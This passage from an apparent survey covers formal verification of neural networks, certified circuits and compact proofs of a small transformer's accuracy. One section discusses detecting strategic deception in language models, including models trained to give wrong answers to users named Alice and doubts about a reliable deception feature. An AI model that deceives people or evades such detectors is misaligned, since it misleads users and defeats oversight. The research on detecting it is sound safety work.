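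The shape of each region mattered as well as its size. Fitting regions to the ways people might reword a question gave better results. Boxes drawn around machine-generated paraphrases had about 200 times the volume of the wider cubes, yet the same verifier succeeded on 50% of the boxes.

This approach depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. A related task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model reworded one of these questions as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which means something different. If that sentence falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

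Image networks have the same problem with small regions. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) found that verified neighbourhoods of the training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered 0% of the test images. A slightly altered training image can fool the network, so the verified region around the original has to stop before it reaches the altered one, and new handwriting usually lies further away than that.

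### Inputs nobody can describe

Ideally, a claim would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in use. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this set of inputs is very hard to define mathematically. An alternative is to prove the claim for a larger set that is easy to describe. For example, if no sequence of ten tokens causes a failure, then no real ten-token prompt does either. But the larger set may contain failures nobody cares about. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a driving network made by Audi. When they allowed every pixel to take any value, the verifier always found counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as unrealistic.

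For averages, enlarging the set can make the bound useless. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as under D, then the failure rate in use is at most K times the failure rate under D. If D picks ten tokens uniformly from 100,000, each prompt has probability 10^−50. A prompt that makes up one in a million real requests has probability 10^−6 in use, so K is at least 10^44, and the bound is useful only if the failure rate under D is below 10^−44. A model can therefore have a very low average failure rate on random tokens and still fail on every sentence a person would write.

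Cheng and colleagues found a practical way to avoid describing the world's roads in advance. They recorded the range of each neuron in a late layer over the training images, for instance −0.1 to 0.6, and proved their claim for all activations within these ranges. While the car is running, a monitor warns if any neuron leaves its range. The proof applies as long as there is no warning.

### Properties of meaning

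Many important properties have no formal statement at all. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that must brake when it sees a stop sign. A stop sign is as hard to define in pixels as a cat, so they propose training a second network g to recognise stop signs and proving this about the driving network f:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Since g is a definite function, this is a formal claim, but it covers only the signs that g recognises. If f and g have both learned to miss the same faded signs, the proof succeeds even though the car doesn't stop at them. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture.

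Gross suggested a similar claim for language models, that a second model reading each output would never judge it unsafe. The claim could hold even if the model produced unsafe outputs that the judge missed, and Gross calls it a very weak proxy for safety. The hope is that a short enough proof would reveal which parts of the model matter for the judge's verdict, and that the same parts matter for actual safety, but nobody has shown this.

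Proving a narrow property can still rule out many failures. Gross gives the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so proving this property also rules out such attacks. An equivalent property for honesty is hard to find, because a deceptive answer need not contain any particular word or trigger any particular action.

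*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The output alone does not establish the model's goals, which the definition refers to, or its beliefs, which are needed to tell a lie from an honest mistake. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips two coins to decide whether it announces that it will trade on insider information and whether it says it will admit this to the user. In one of the four outcomes, it announces that it will trade and hide it, though it has no intention to deceive anyone. A rule forbidding that sentence would also forbid it in a novel and would miss a lie in different words.

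### Using a feature as the definition

Neuron activations may be able to define a property when the output cannot. For a given digit, Geng and colleagues listed neurons that are reliably on and others that are reliably off when the network processes images of it. They then used a verifier to check whether the network assigns that digit's label to every input with this pattern. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, compared with 0% for the neighbourhoods.

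The patterns only approximate the digits. The loosest pattern for 0 used neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of a 0. It matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, along with 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern matched only one image of another digit but missed about 200 of the zeros. A proof about such a pattern guarantees how the network will classify an image, but that classification may be wrong.

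In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed a formal language for claims about concepts, such as "if the network predicts truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". To measure a concept such as wheels, they use a learned map to translate the network's activations into the space of a separate image-and-text model, then compare the result with the direction that model associates with the word "wheels". They could check only statistically whether this direction matches what a person means by "wheels".

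Features from a sparse autoencoder could play the same role, since each is a definite function of the activations, but whoever writes the claim must still define when a feature counts as active. The autoencoder in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be set to zero because other features have grown, even if its own value has not changed. A claim that a "deception" feature stays at zero after this step would be easier to satisfy than a claim that its value before the step stays low.

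Cheng and colleagues' work on the Audi network shows what else is needed. They trained a classifier h on late-layer neurons to recognise images in which the road bends right. They wanted the network never to suggest steering far left on such a road, and this follows from two statements:

- whenever h fires, the network does not steer far left;
- whenever the road bends right, h fires.

They proved the first statement, provided that the monitor gives no warning. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspected that a flaw in the network was the reason. The second statement cannot be proved, only tested on images that people have labelled, because "the road bends right" has no formal definition. False alarms by h do not weaken the guarantee, since they only add cases to the proof, but the guarantee does not cover bends that h misses.

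If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and h misses it, Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the training images are also safe. When bends are rare, this probability can be high even if h misses many of them. For example, if one image in a hundred shows a bend and h misses a tenth of the bends, γ is 0.001. The guarantee then has a probability of 99.9% but doesn't cover 10% of the bends, so someone judging such a proof should ask for the miss rate among bends. *RepV* (2025), which uses a learned space to judge whether plans obey rules written in ordinary language, also estimates its reliability from labelled examples, and the estimate holds only if later cases come from the same distribution.

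Some concepts have no usable feature. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on the late layers to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, but these did little better than a coin flip. The network had probably discarded that information because choosing a path did not require it.

To verify honesty, one would want to prove that a deception feature never fires on covered inputs, and to know that it would fire whenever the model deceived someone. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a feature must exist. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents them. Deception could arise in the same way, from many separate calculations with no common internal cause.

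Testing a candidate deception feature is also harder than testing a bend detector. People can look at photographs and count the bends that a detector missed. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to do the same for a deception feature. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to users called Alice, but this may be a reflex that involves no attempt to make Alice believe anything. A feature that detects the reflex could miss a planned lie.

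## Certifying that a circuit agrees with its network

Ablation tests on sampled inputs cannot bound the difference between a circuit and its network. Suppose a network computes x + 10·ReLU(x − 1), and a researcher proposes a circuit that computes only x, with the other term set to zero. The circuit matches the network exactly on every sample where x is at most 1, because the ReLU outputs zero there, but at x = 1.1 the two outputs differ by 1. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to rule out such differences over a whole region of inputs, and search for small circuits that pass this check.

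### Evidence that sampled scores are fragile

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2. It helps the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The full model gives "Mary" a higher logit (the raw score for a possible next word) than "John", and the circuit was originally reported to recover 87% of that gap. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes of method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

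Some of this spread arises because the score divides by the full model's gap, so it becomes extremely large when that gap is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from the definition of the score rather than a defect in the circuit.

However, bad cases also appear under a measure without that division. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Over a million pairs of prompts and replacement activations, the circuit for the "John and Mary" task had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active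 in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing year ranges did better, with a maximum of 5.31, and its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

More sampling gives only limited assurance. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% probability, but this places no limit on the remaining 1% of cases. Sampled scores can also lead an automated search to the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method and finds that the faithfulness score is sometimes higher for the worse one. In one group of wrongly ranked pairs, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance on held-out prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

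### Two kinds of robustness

Hadad and colleagues define two properties that must hold over a continuous region Z. In their experiments, Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel. G denotes the network and C denotes the circuit.

A circuit is input-robust if, with the removed components held at fixed values such as zero,

for all z in Z: |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ

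In the opening example, if Z is all x within 0.02 of 1 and δ is 0.5, the outputs differ by at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the circuit is input-robust. If Z instead includes all x within 0.1 of 1, the difference reaches 1 and the property fails.

The choice of fixed values can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit must include it. If its value is instead replaced with one from another prompt, the positions are preserved and the circuit does not need the connection.

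Patching robustness therefore covers a range of replacement values. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the removed components take the values they would have had on some other input z:

for all z in Z: |C(x, with removed components as on z) − G(x)| ≤ δ

This is a restricted form of worst-case ablation. The replacement values can be the most damaging ones available, but the network must be able to produce them together on a single input in Z. The strictness of the test depends heavily on the size of Z. For example, if Z contains only x, the removed components keep their original values, and even an empty circuit passes.

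### Joining the network and the circuit

A verifier normally analyses one network, but both properties compare two computations. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the computations into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding.

For input robustness, they place a copy of the circuit, with constants in place of the removed components, beside the full network and feed the same z to both. The combined network outputs both sets of scores. Checking agreement is then an ordinary verification query in which the forbidden outputs are those where the two sets of scores differ by more than δ.

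For patching robustness, the first half runs the full network on z, which ranges over Z, and the second half runs the circuit on x. Extra connections carry the values of the removed components from the full network to the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with G(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. Checking both properties at once takes three branches: one supplies replacement values, one runs the full network, and one runs the circuit.

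### Bounding and case-splitting

The combined network contains every circuit neuron twice, so interval bounds on it suffer from the dependency problem. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues use, starts with a tighter method. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, if the input u to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and h > 0, then

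αu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Working backwards from the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, choosing the upper or lower one according to the sign of the weight it meets. It ends with a linear function of the inputs, whose smallest or largest value over a box is easy to compute. It can adjust α to tighten the result.

For two copied neurons with input x in [−1, 1], the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. Setting α = 1/2 gives a bound of 1/2, although the true difference is 0. If δ is 0.1, this bound is too loose to decide the query, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, so the difference is 0 in each case and the proof succeeds.

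Splitting the input range one pixel at a time is inefficient for images because they have so many pixels. The verifier can instead split on a neuron, assuming in one case that its input is at least zero and in the other that it is negative. Older bound-propagation methods could not use that assumption when bounding the rest of the network. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added adjustable multipliers, the β in the tool's name, to include the assumption in those bounds. Splitting every undecided ReLU eventually settles any query, but each split can double the number of cases.

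α,β-CROWN typically first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries one bounding pass, and splits only if neither resolves the query. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of splitting for most queries. If time runs out while a search is testing whether it can drop a component, the component stays, because the verifier has not certified the circuit without it. A certified circuit can therefore contain unnecessary components that the verifier could not rule out in time.

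### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to distinguish four senses of "minimal". The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines its six components with XOR, written ⊕. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, so a bit XORed with itself gives 0.

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

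The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. Here a circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six: removing v₁ breaks it, though v₆ is useless |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
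| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit has unnecessary components, because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together but not separately. The subset-minimal circuit computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, which neither of its components can do alone. Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is also locally minimal, so the table uses all six components.

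### Searching for a small circuit

The greedy algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove each component once, usually from the last layer to the first. It keeps a removal if the circuit remains faithful. With n components this takes n queries, and at some point the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit. The exhaustive version repeats the pass until no remaining component can be removed. It ends with a locally minimal circuit after at most n + (n − 1) + … + 1 queries, which is 595 for n = 34.

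Binary search needs only about log₂ n queries, or six for n = 34. It puts the components in order and tries to remove the first half at once. If that fails, it tries a smaller block, and if it succeeds, a larger one. It guarantees only a quasi-minimal result.

Binary search has a weaker guarantee than a greedy pass, but it can return a smaller circuit. On the XOR network, a greedy pass from v₆ back to v₁ removes v₆ but cannot remove any other component on its own, so it returns five components. Binary search in the same order removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, then fails to remove v₃ as well, so it returns v₁, v₂ and v₃ after two queries. If binary search started from v₁ instead, it would return all six components.

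The greedy search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For instance, v₁ is faithful alone but not with v₂. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the result C contained a smaller faithful circuit, and let c be a component of C outside it. When the search tested removing c, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity they were faithful, so the search would have removed c.

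Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test of input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies replacement values must contain the input region. Second, the possible activations must be closed under mixing, meaning that if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the region can produce the whole combination. Under these conditions, restoring a component only narrows the values it can take, so the worst case cannot get worse.

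The mixing condition is demanding. Two copied neurons violate it, because one input might give both the value 0 and another might give both the value 1, but no input gives one neuron 0 and the other 1. The experiments rely on the condition without checking it. Timeouts can also break monotonicity, since the verifier may certify a small circuit but run out of time on a larger one. The circuits are therefore guaranteed to be subset-minimal only if monotonicity holds, but their certified agreement with the network does not depend on it.

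Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one, so removing the whole group from the network breaks faithfulness. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains a and at least one of b and c. The minimal blocking sets are then {a} and {b, c}. The smallest sets that contain a member of each are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for any monotonic test, the smallest set containing a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit.

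Finding every blocking set would take too long, so the search covers only groups of up to three components. For 34 neurons there are 6,579 such groups, and the queries can run in parallel. A solver then finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from each blocking set found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and if the verifier certifies the set, no smaller faithful circuit exists. The lower bound is valid only if the verifier has found an actual violation for every group counted as blocking, since a timeout doesn't show that a violation exists.

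### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. The MNIST network has 34 neurons, including its ten outputs, and 10,479 parameters. The components of the other three are convolutional filters, each of which detects one small pattern across the image. One network classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to cover three images, usually from the same class, and the region around each image.

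They ran the greedy search twice on each set of images, once testing agreement only on the images and once using the verifier. They then checked the circuits from the image-only search over the same regions. The table gives averages over at least 100 sets of images for each network.

| Network and components | ε | δ | Size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, certified search | Time, certified search |
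|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average. The certified search guarantees that all its circuits are robust, so the more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that robust ones needed only one to three more components. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of checks that timed out.

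The size advantage disappears as the region grows. At ε = 0.05, certified MNIST circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. For TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. Such a circuit is almost the whole network, so certifying that the two agree establishes little.

The tolerances are also large. For the classifiers, δ limits the change in the logit of the correct class. If the other logits stay the same, an increase of 2 multiplies the odds of that class by e², or about 7, and an increase of 5 multiplies them by about 148. A circuit can therefore pass but choose a different class from the network. The margin argument in the previous section needs a bound on every class's score. Hadad and colleagues tried such a bound on MNIST with δ = 4, and the certified circuits grew to 28.1 neurons. Even then,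 a circuit's margin would have to exceed 8 to guarantee that the network chooses the same class.

Patching robustness showed a similar contrast. When the removed components could take any values from the surrounding region, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing those components with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance. On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. They were probably smaller because the test was milder, since activations from nearby images are closer to the original ones than zeros are. Halving the radius reduced the certified circuits to 11.3 neurons. On CIFAR-10, with a tight tolerance of 0.1, the certified search took an hour and a half and removed only about six of the 72 filters.

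A final experiment required both kinds of robustness for 50 MNIST images, taken one at a time. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound from the blocking sets, so they are as small as possible if the monotonicity assumption holds. In one case the procedure returned an empty circuit, because the conditions were so loose that no components were needed to meet them. The researchers excluded this case, but any certified circuit should be checked for the same problem, since a certificate is vacuous if an empty or random circuit also passes.

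### Beyond the certified region

Each certificate covers the neighbourhoods of three images and does not extend to a fourth image of the same digit. A different set of three may produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that this can happen even with similar data because a search keeps the highest-scoring components, so small changes in the scores can produce large changes in the circuit. Wu and colleagues found that rewording prompts changes the circuit in language models, because different sentence templates tend to activate different parts of the model.

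*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit is stable under changes to the data. The method runs a circuit search many times, dropping each example with probability p in each run, and keeps a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. With high statistical confidence, that decision stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The method treats the search as a black box and needs no verifier, so it works on GPT-2. But the guarantee covers only which components the search selects, so a stable circuit can still disagree with the network.

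Agreement also does not identify the network's mechanism. In the XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both exactly faithful, yet they share no components and compute the answer differently. When a model has two faithful circuits with little overlap, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls strong non-uniqueness, a verifier could certify either one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise says that the guarantees of Hadad and colleagues certify a circuit's behaviour but do not supply a unique correct circuit.

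A certificate also doesn't show that anybody understands the circuit. The search doesn't require an account of what any neuron or filter represents, and it returns a list of components rather than an algorithm. Hadad and colleagues looked informally at one filter that appeared only in the certified circuit for a picture of a bird. It responded strongly to the part of the image where an adversarial change was concentrated, which may explain why the circuit needed it. The proof would still be valid if this explanation were wrong.

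A circuit can also fail to simplify the network at all. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, asked whether circuits in a modified model the size of GPT-2 choose the right closing bracket for every prompt in a fixed list. Small circuits came close but made mistakes on prompts outside the data used to find them. The only exact circuit for this task kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

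## Proving a transformer's accuracy from its reverse-engineered algorithm

Hadad and colleagues' verifier can certify a circuit even if nobody knows what the circuit does. Gross and colleagues instead started by working out the algorithm their transformers use to pick the largest of four numbers, then used it to decide which inputs a proof could treat together. Their best short proof covers all 16.8 million inputs and certifies an accuracy of about 95%, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model on every input. When they tried to shorten the proof further, the guarantee weakened quickly, and the cause also affects larger networks.

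### How the model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a small transformer from different random starting points. Each copy was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. The transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, biases or layer normalisation. It represents each number from 0 to 63 as a vector with 32 entries and has 8,320 weights.

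The model gives its answer at the last position in the sequence, and the number at that position is the query. The attention head scores all four numbers against the query, and the output is a logit for each of the 64 possible answers. If q is the query and t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers, so that t₄ = q, then apart from small terms for position the model computes

s(q, t) = E_q Q Kᵀ E_tᵀ / √32

wᵢ = e^s(q, tᵢ) / (e^s(q, t₁) + … + e^s(q, t₄))

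logits = w₁ · E_t₁ V O U + … + w₄ · E_t₄ V O U + E_q U

Here E_t is the vector for the number t, the other capital letters are weight matrices, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

The formula splits the model into three parts. The query-key circuit, E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ, is a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, with one entry for each pair of query and number. The output-value circuit, E V O U, is a table of the same size that lists how much attending to each number raises the logit of each possible answer. The direct path, E U, carries the query to the output without using the attention head. Within each part, there are no nonlinearities between the matrices, so a program can multiply them once and then look up the entries.

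Gross and colleagues examined these tables and found that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the query. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39 and 12 times as much as 38. In most rows of the output-value table, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to a number usually raises that number's own logit the most.

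Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The direct path and the position terms have little effect. Setting the position part of the attention scores to zero left the average accuracy at 99.9%.

### Length and tightness

The general argument behind each proof applies to all 151 models, and it is short compared with a record of running the program that computes the bound. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure tightness by dividing the certified accuracy by the true accuracy.

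Running the model on only some of the inputs can give a proof anywhere between the empty proof, which certifies 0% accuracy, and the brute-force proof, which gives the exact accuracy. An interpretation has to beat this baseline. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) credits Gross and colleagues with first mapping the best available trade-offs between proof length and tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* uses tightness to measure an explanation's accuracy and length to measure its simplicity.

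Gross explained to Filan that a proof's length counts only the work of checking it, not finding it. A compact proof can therefore include a table of hints that took hours to compute, if the program can verify them quickly.

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations. This seems high, because one run of a model this size takes roughly 2^16 operations, so running it on all 2^24 sequences would take about 2^40. Even if 2^40 is the right figure, their next proof is more than 30,000 times shorter.

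### Pure sequences and the cubic proof

Gross told Filan that the first large reduction in the proof's computation requires only the insight that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

The model is right when the correct answer has a higher logit than every wrong one. For a particular wrong answer, let v_t be the amount by which attending to t favours it over the correct answer, and let c be the amount by which the direct path favours it. Let u_t = e^s(q, t) be the attention that t gets before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Leaving position aside, the wrong answer's lead is

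c + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₄v₄) / (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it does not change the sign. The wrong answer therefore loses exactly when

u₁(v₁ + c) + u₂(v₂ + c) + u₃(v₃ + c) + u₄(v₄ + c) < 0

If the largest number and the query stay the same, changing one of the other numbers changes only one term in this sum. Suppose that in the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the terms for 50 and the query 30 add up to −12, the term for 10 is 1 and the term for 20 is 3, for a total of −8. The sequence 10, 10, 50, 30 then gives −10, and 20, 20, 50, 30 gives −6. The first sequence's total is the average of these two, so it is negative if they both are. So if a model answers correctly on the second and third sequences, it also answers correctly on the first.

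Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most one distinct number besides its largest number and its query. They prove that any sequence is safe if the pure sequences made from its numbers are safe, and they call this property convexity. The program then has to check only about 179,000 combinations of the largest number, the query, the third number and how many times the third number appears, instead of 16.8 million sequences.

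The order of the numbers still has a small effect through the position terms. The program applies a worst-case ablation to these terms instead of checking every order. It uses the order that directs attention in the most harmful way, and separately sets the position terms in the output to their most harmful value, even if no real sequence produces both.

The cubic proof keeps the actual attention scores for each combination. A simpler argument would instead let the attention weights take any values and check only the extremes, since a weighted average can never exceed its largest element. But one extreme puts all the attention on a number other than the largest, so the certified accuracy would be 0%.

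The program calculates an accuracy from these checks by counting the sequences it has certified. Suppose the largest number is 50, the query is 30, and the other three positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. If 48 of the 50 possible smaller numbers pass the check, the program certifies the 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences whose two smaller numbers are both among those 48. It counts the other 588 as wrong, although the model may answer many of them correctly.

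On average over the 151 models, this proof certifies 95.31% accuracy with about 2^25 operations. It is called cubic because the number of operations grows with v³k², where v is the number of possible values and k is the sequence length.

The advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. Gross and colleagues applied the same proof to models trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. They estimate that a brute-force proof for 20 numbers would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. This is the clearest evidence that interpreting a model can make an otherwise infeasible proof practical.

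### Getting below cubic cost

Gross told Filan that to look for a shorter proof, one first limits the computation, for example to an amount that grows only with v², and then decides which distinctions between inputs to keep within that limit. Under the v² limit, the program can no longer examine every combination of largest number, query and third number. Gross and colleagues built 100 proof strategies of this kind by choosing different shortcuts.

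One shortcut relies on the model giving little attention to numbers far below the largest. In the most closely studied model, copying the largest number favours the correct answer by at least 7 logits in about 96% of cases. Another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 logits if it gets as much attention as the largest. A number 1 below the largest gets about a third of that attention, which reduces the effect to about 13. At 3 below, the effect is about 1.1, so it hardly matters which number it is.

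The program therefore groups together all numbers at least g below the largest and assumes the most harmful output among them. The best gap g depends on the combination and is usually between 1 and 5. The program counts sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong, and these make up about 6.9% of all sequences for this model. A straightforward search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the proof needs only the finished table of gaps and a check that each one works.

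Another shortcut handles the direct path and the attention head separately, which reintroduces the dependency problem seen with the two copied neurons. The "mean+diff" trick recovers much of what this loses. In this invented example, each entry is how much one part of the model adds to the correct answer's logit minus how much it adds to a wrong answer's, for a fixed largest number.

| | Direct path, query A | Direct path, query B | Direct path, mean | Attention head |
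|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against wrong answer 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Against wrong answer 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The smallest total margin is 10, for instance against wrong answer 1, where the direct path contributes 0 and the attention head contributes 10. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines the direct path's value for wrong answer 1 with the attention head's value for wrong answer 2.

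The trick replaces the direct path by its mean over the queries and bounds the deviations from the mean separately. The smallest sum of mean and attention head is 10, from 10 + 0 against wrong answer 2. The largest downward deviation is 1, for query A against wrong answer 1. The resulting bound is 10 − 1 = 9, close to the true value of 10. In general, if f depends on x and y, g depends on y and z, and m(y) is the mean of f over x, then

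min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [m(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − m(y)]

The program never has to consider x, y and z together. The inequality holds for any function m, but it gives a good bound only if f varies little with x. The interpretation suggested that this is true of the direct path, which depends little on the query. The trick raised the average certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the number of operations, after rounding, stayed the same.

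### Approximating the attention table

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the full query-key table. This would be unnecessary if attention depended only on the size of a number, because the table would then have rank one, with each entry a product a_q · b_t of one value for the query and one for the number.

Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. In the query-key table, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second largest about 13. In the largest piece, a_q is almost the same for every query, and b_t rises with t. The proof computes this piece exactly and bounds the rest. It uses the 64 values of b_t directly and does not rely on their steady rise, so it needs less of the interpretation than one might expect.

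Adding the same amount to every attention score for a query leaves the attention weights unchanged. The proof therefore only has to bound how much the remainder's entries can differ within a row. If the remainder is a product AB, the difference between entries i and j of row r satisfies

(AB)_ri − (AB)_rj ≤ Σ_k |A_rk| · (largest difference within row k of B)

This avoids computing AB, but it assumes that all the terms push in the same direction.

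The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the counts rounded to powers of two. "Free values" are the numbers the proof still has to look up or compute because its interpretation does not supply them. The approximations in the lower rows build on the sub-cubic proof.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Free values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
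| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Query-key table approximated | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Direct path approximated | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Both approximated | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Query-key remainder bounded without multiplying its factors | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| The same, with the direct path approximated | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The method used to bound the remainder can affect the certified accuracy more than the remainder's size does. When Gross and colleagues bounded the direct path's remainder using only its largest singular value, the certified accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences in which all four numbers are equal and large enough for the model to copy correctly.

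In this model, the approximations below the sub-cubic proof lower the certified accuracy by up to 42 percentage points but barely reduce the number of operations, which stays near 2^21. They would not help much with a larger vocabulary either, because every version still multiplies out the output-value table, which takes a number of operations that grows with v² times the model's width. They are mainly useful for testing how far each part of the proof can be shortened.

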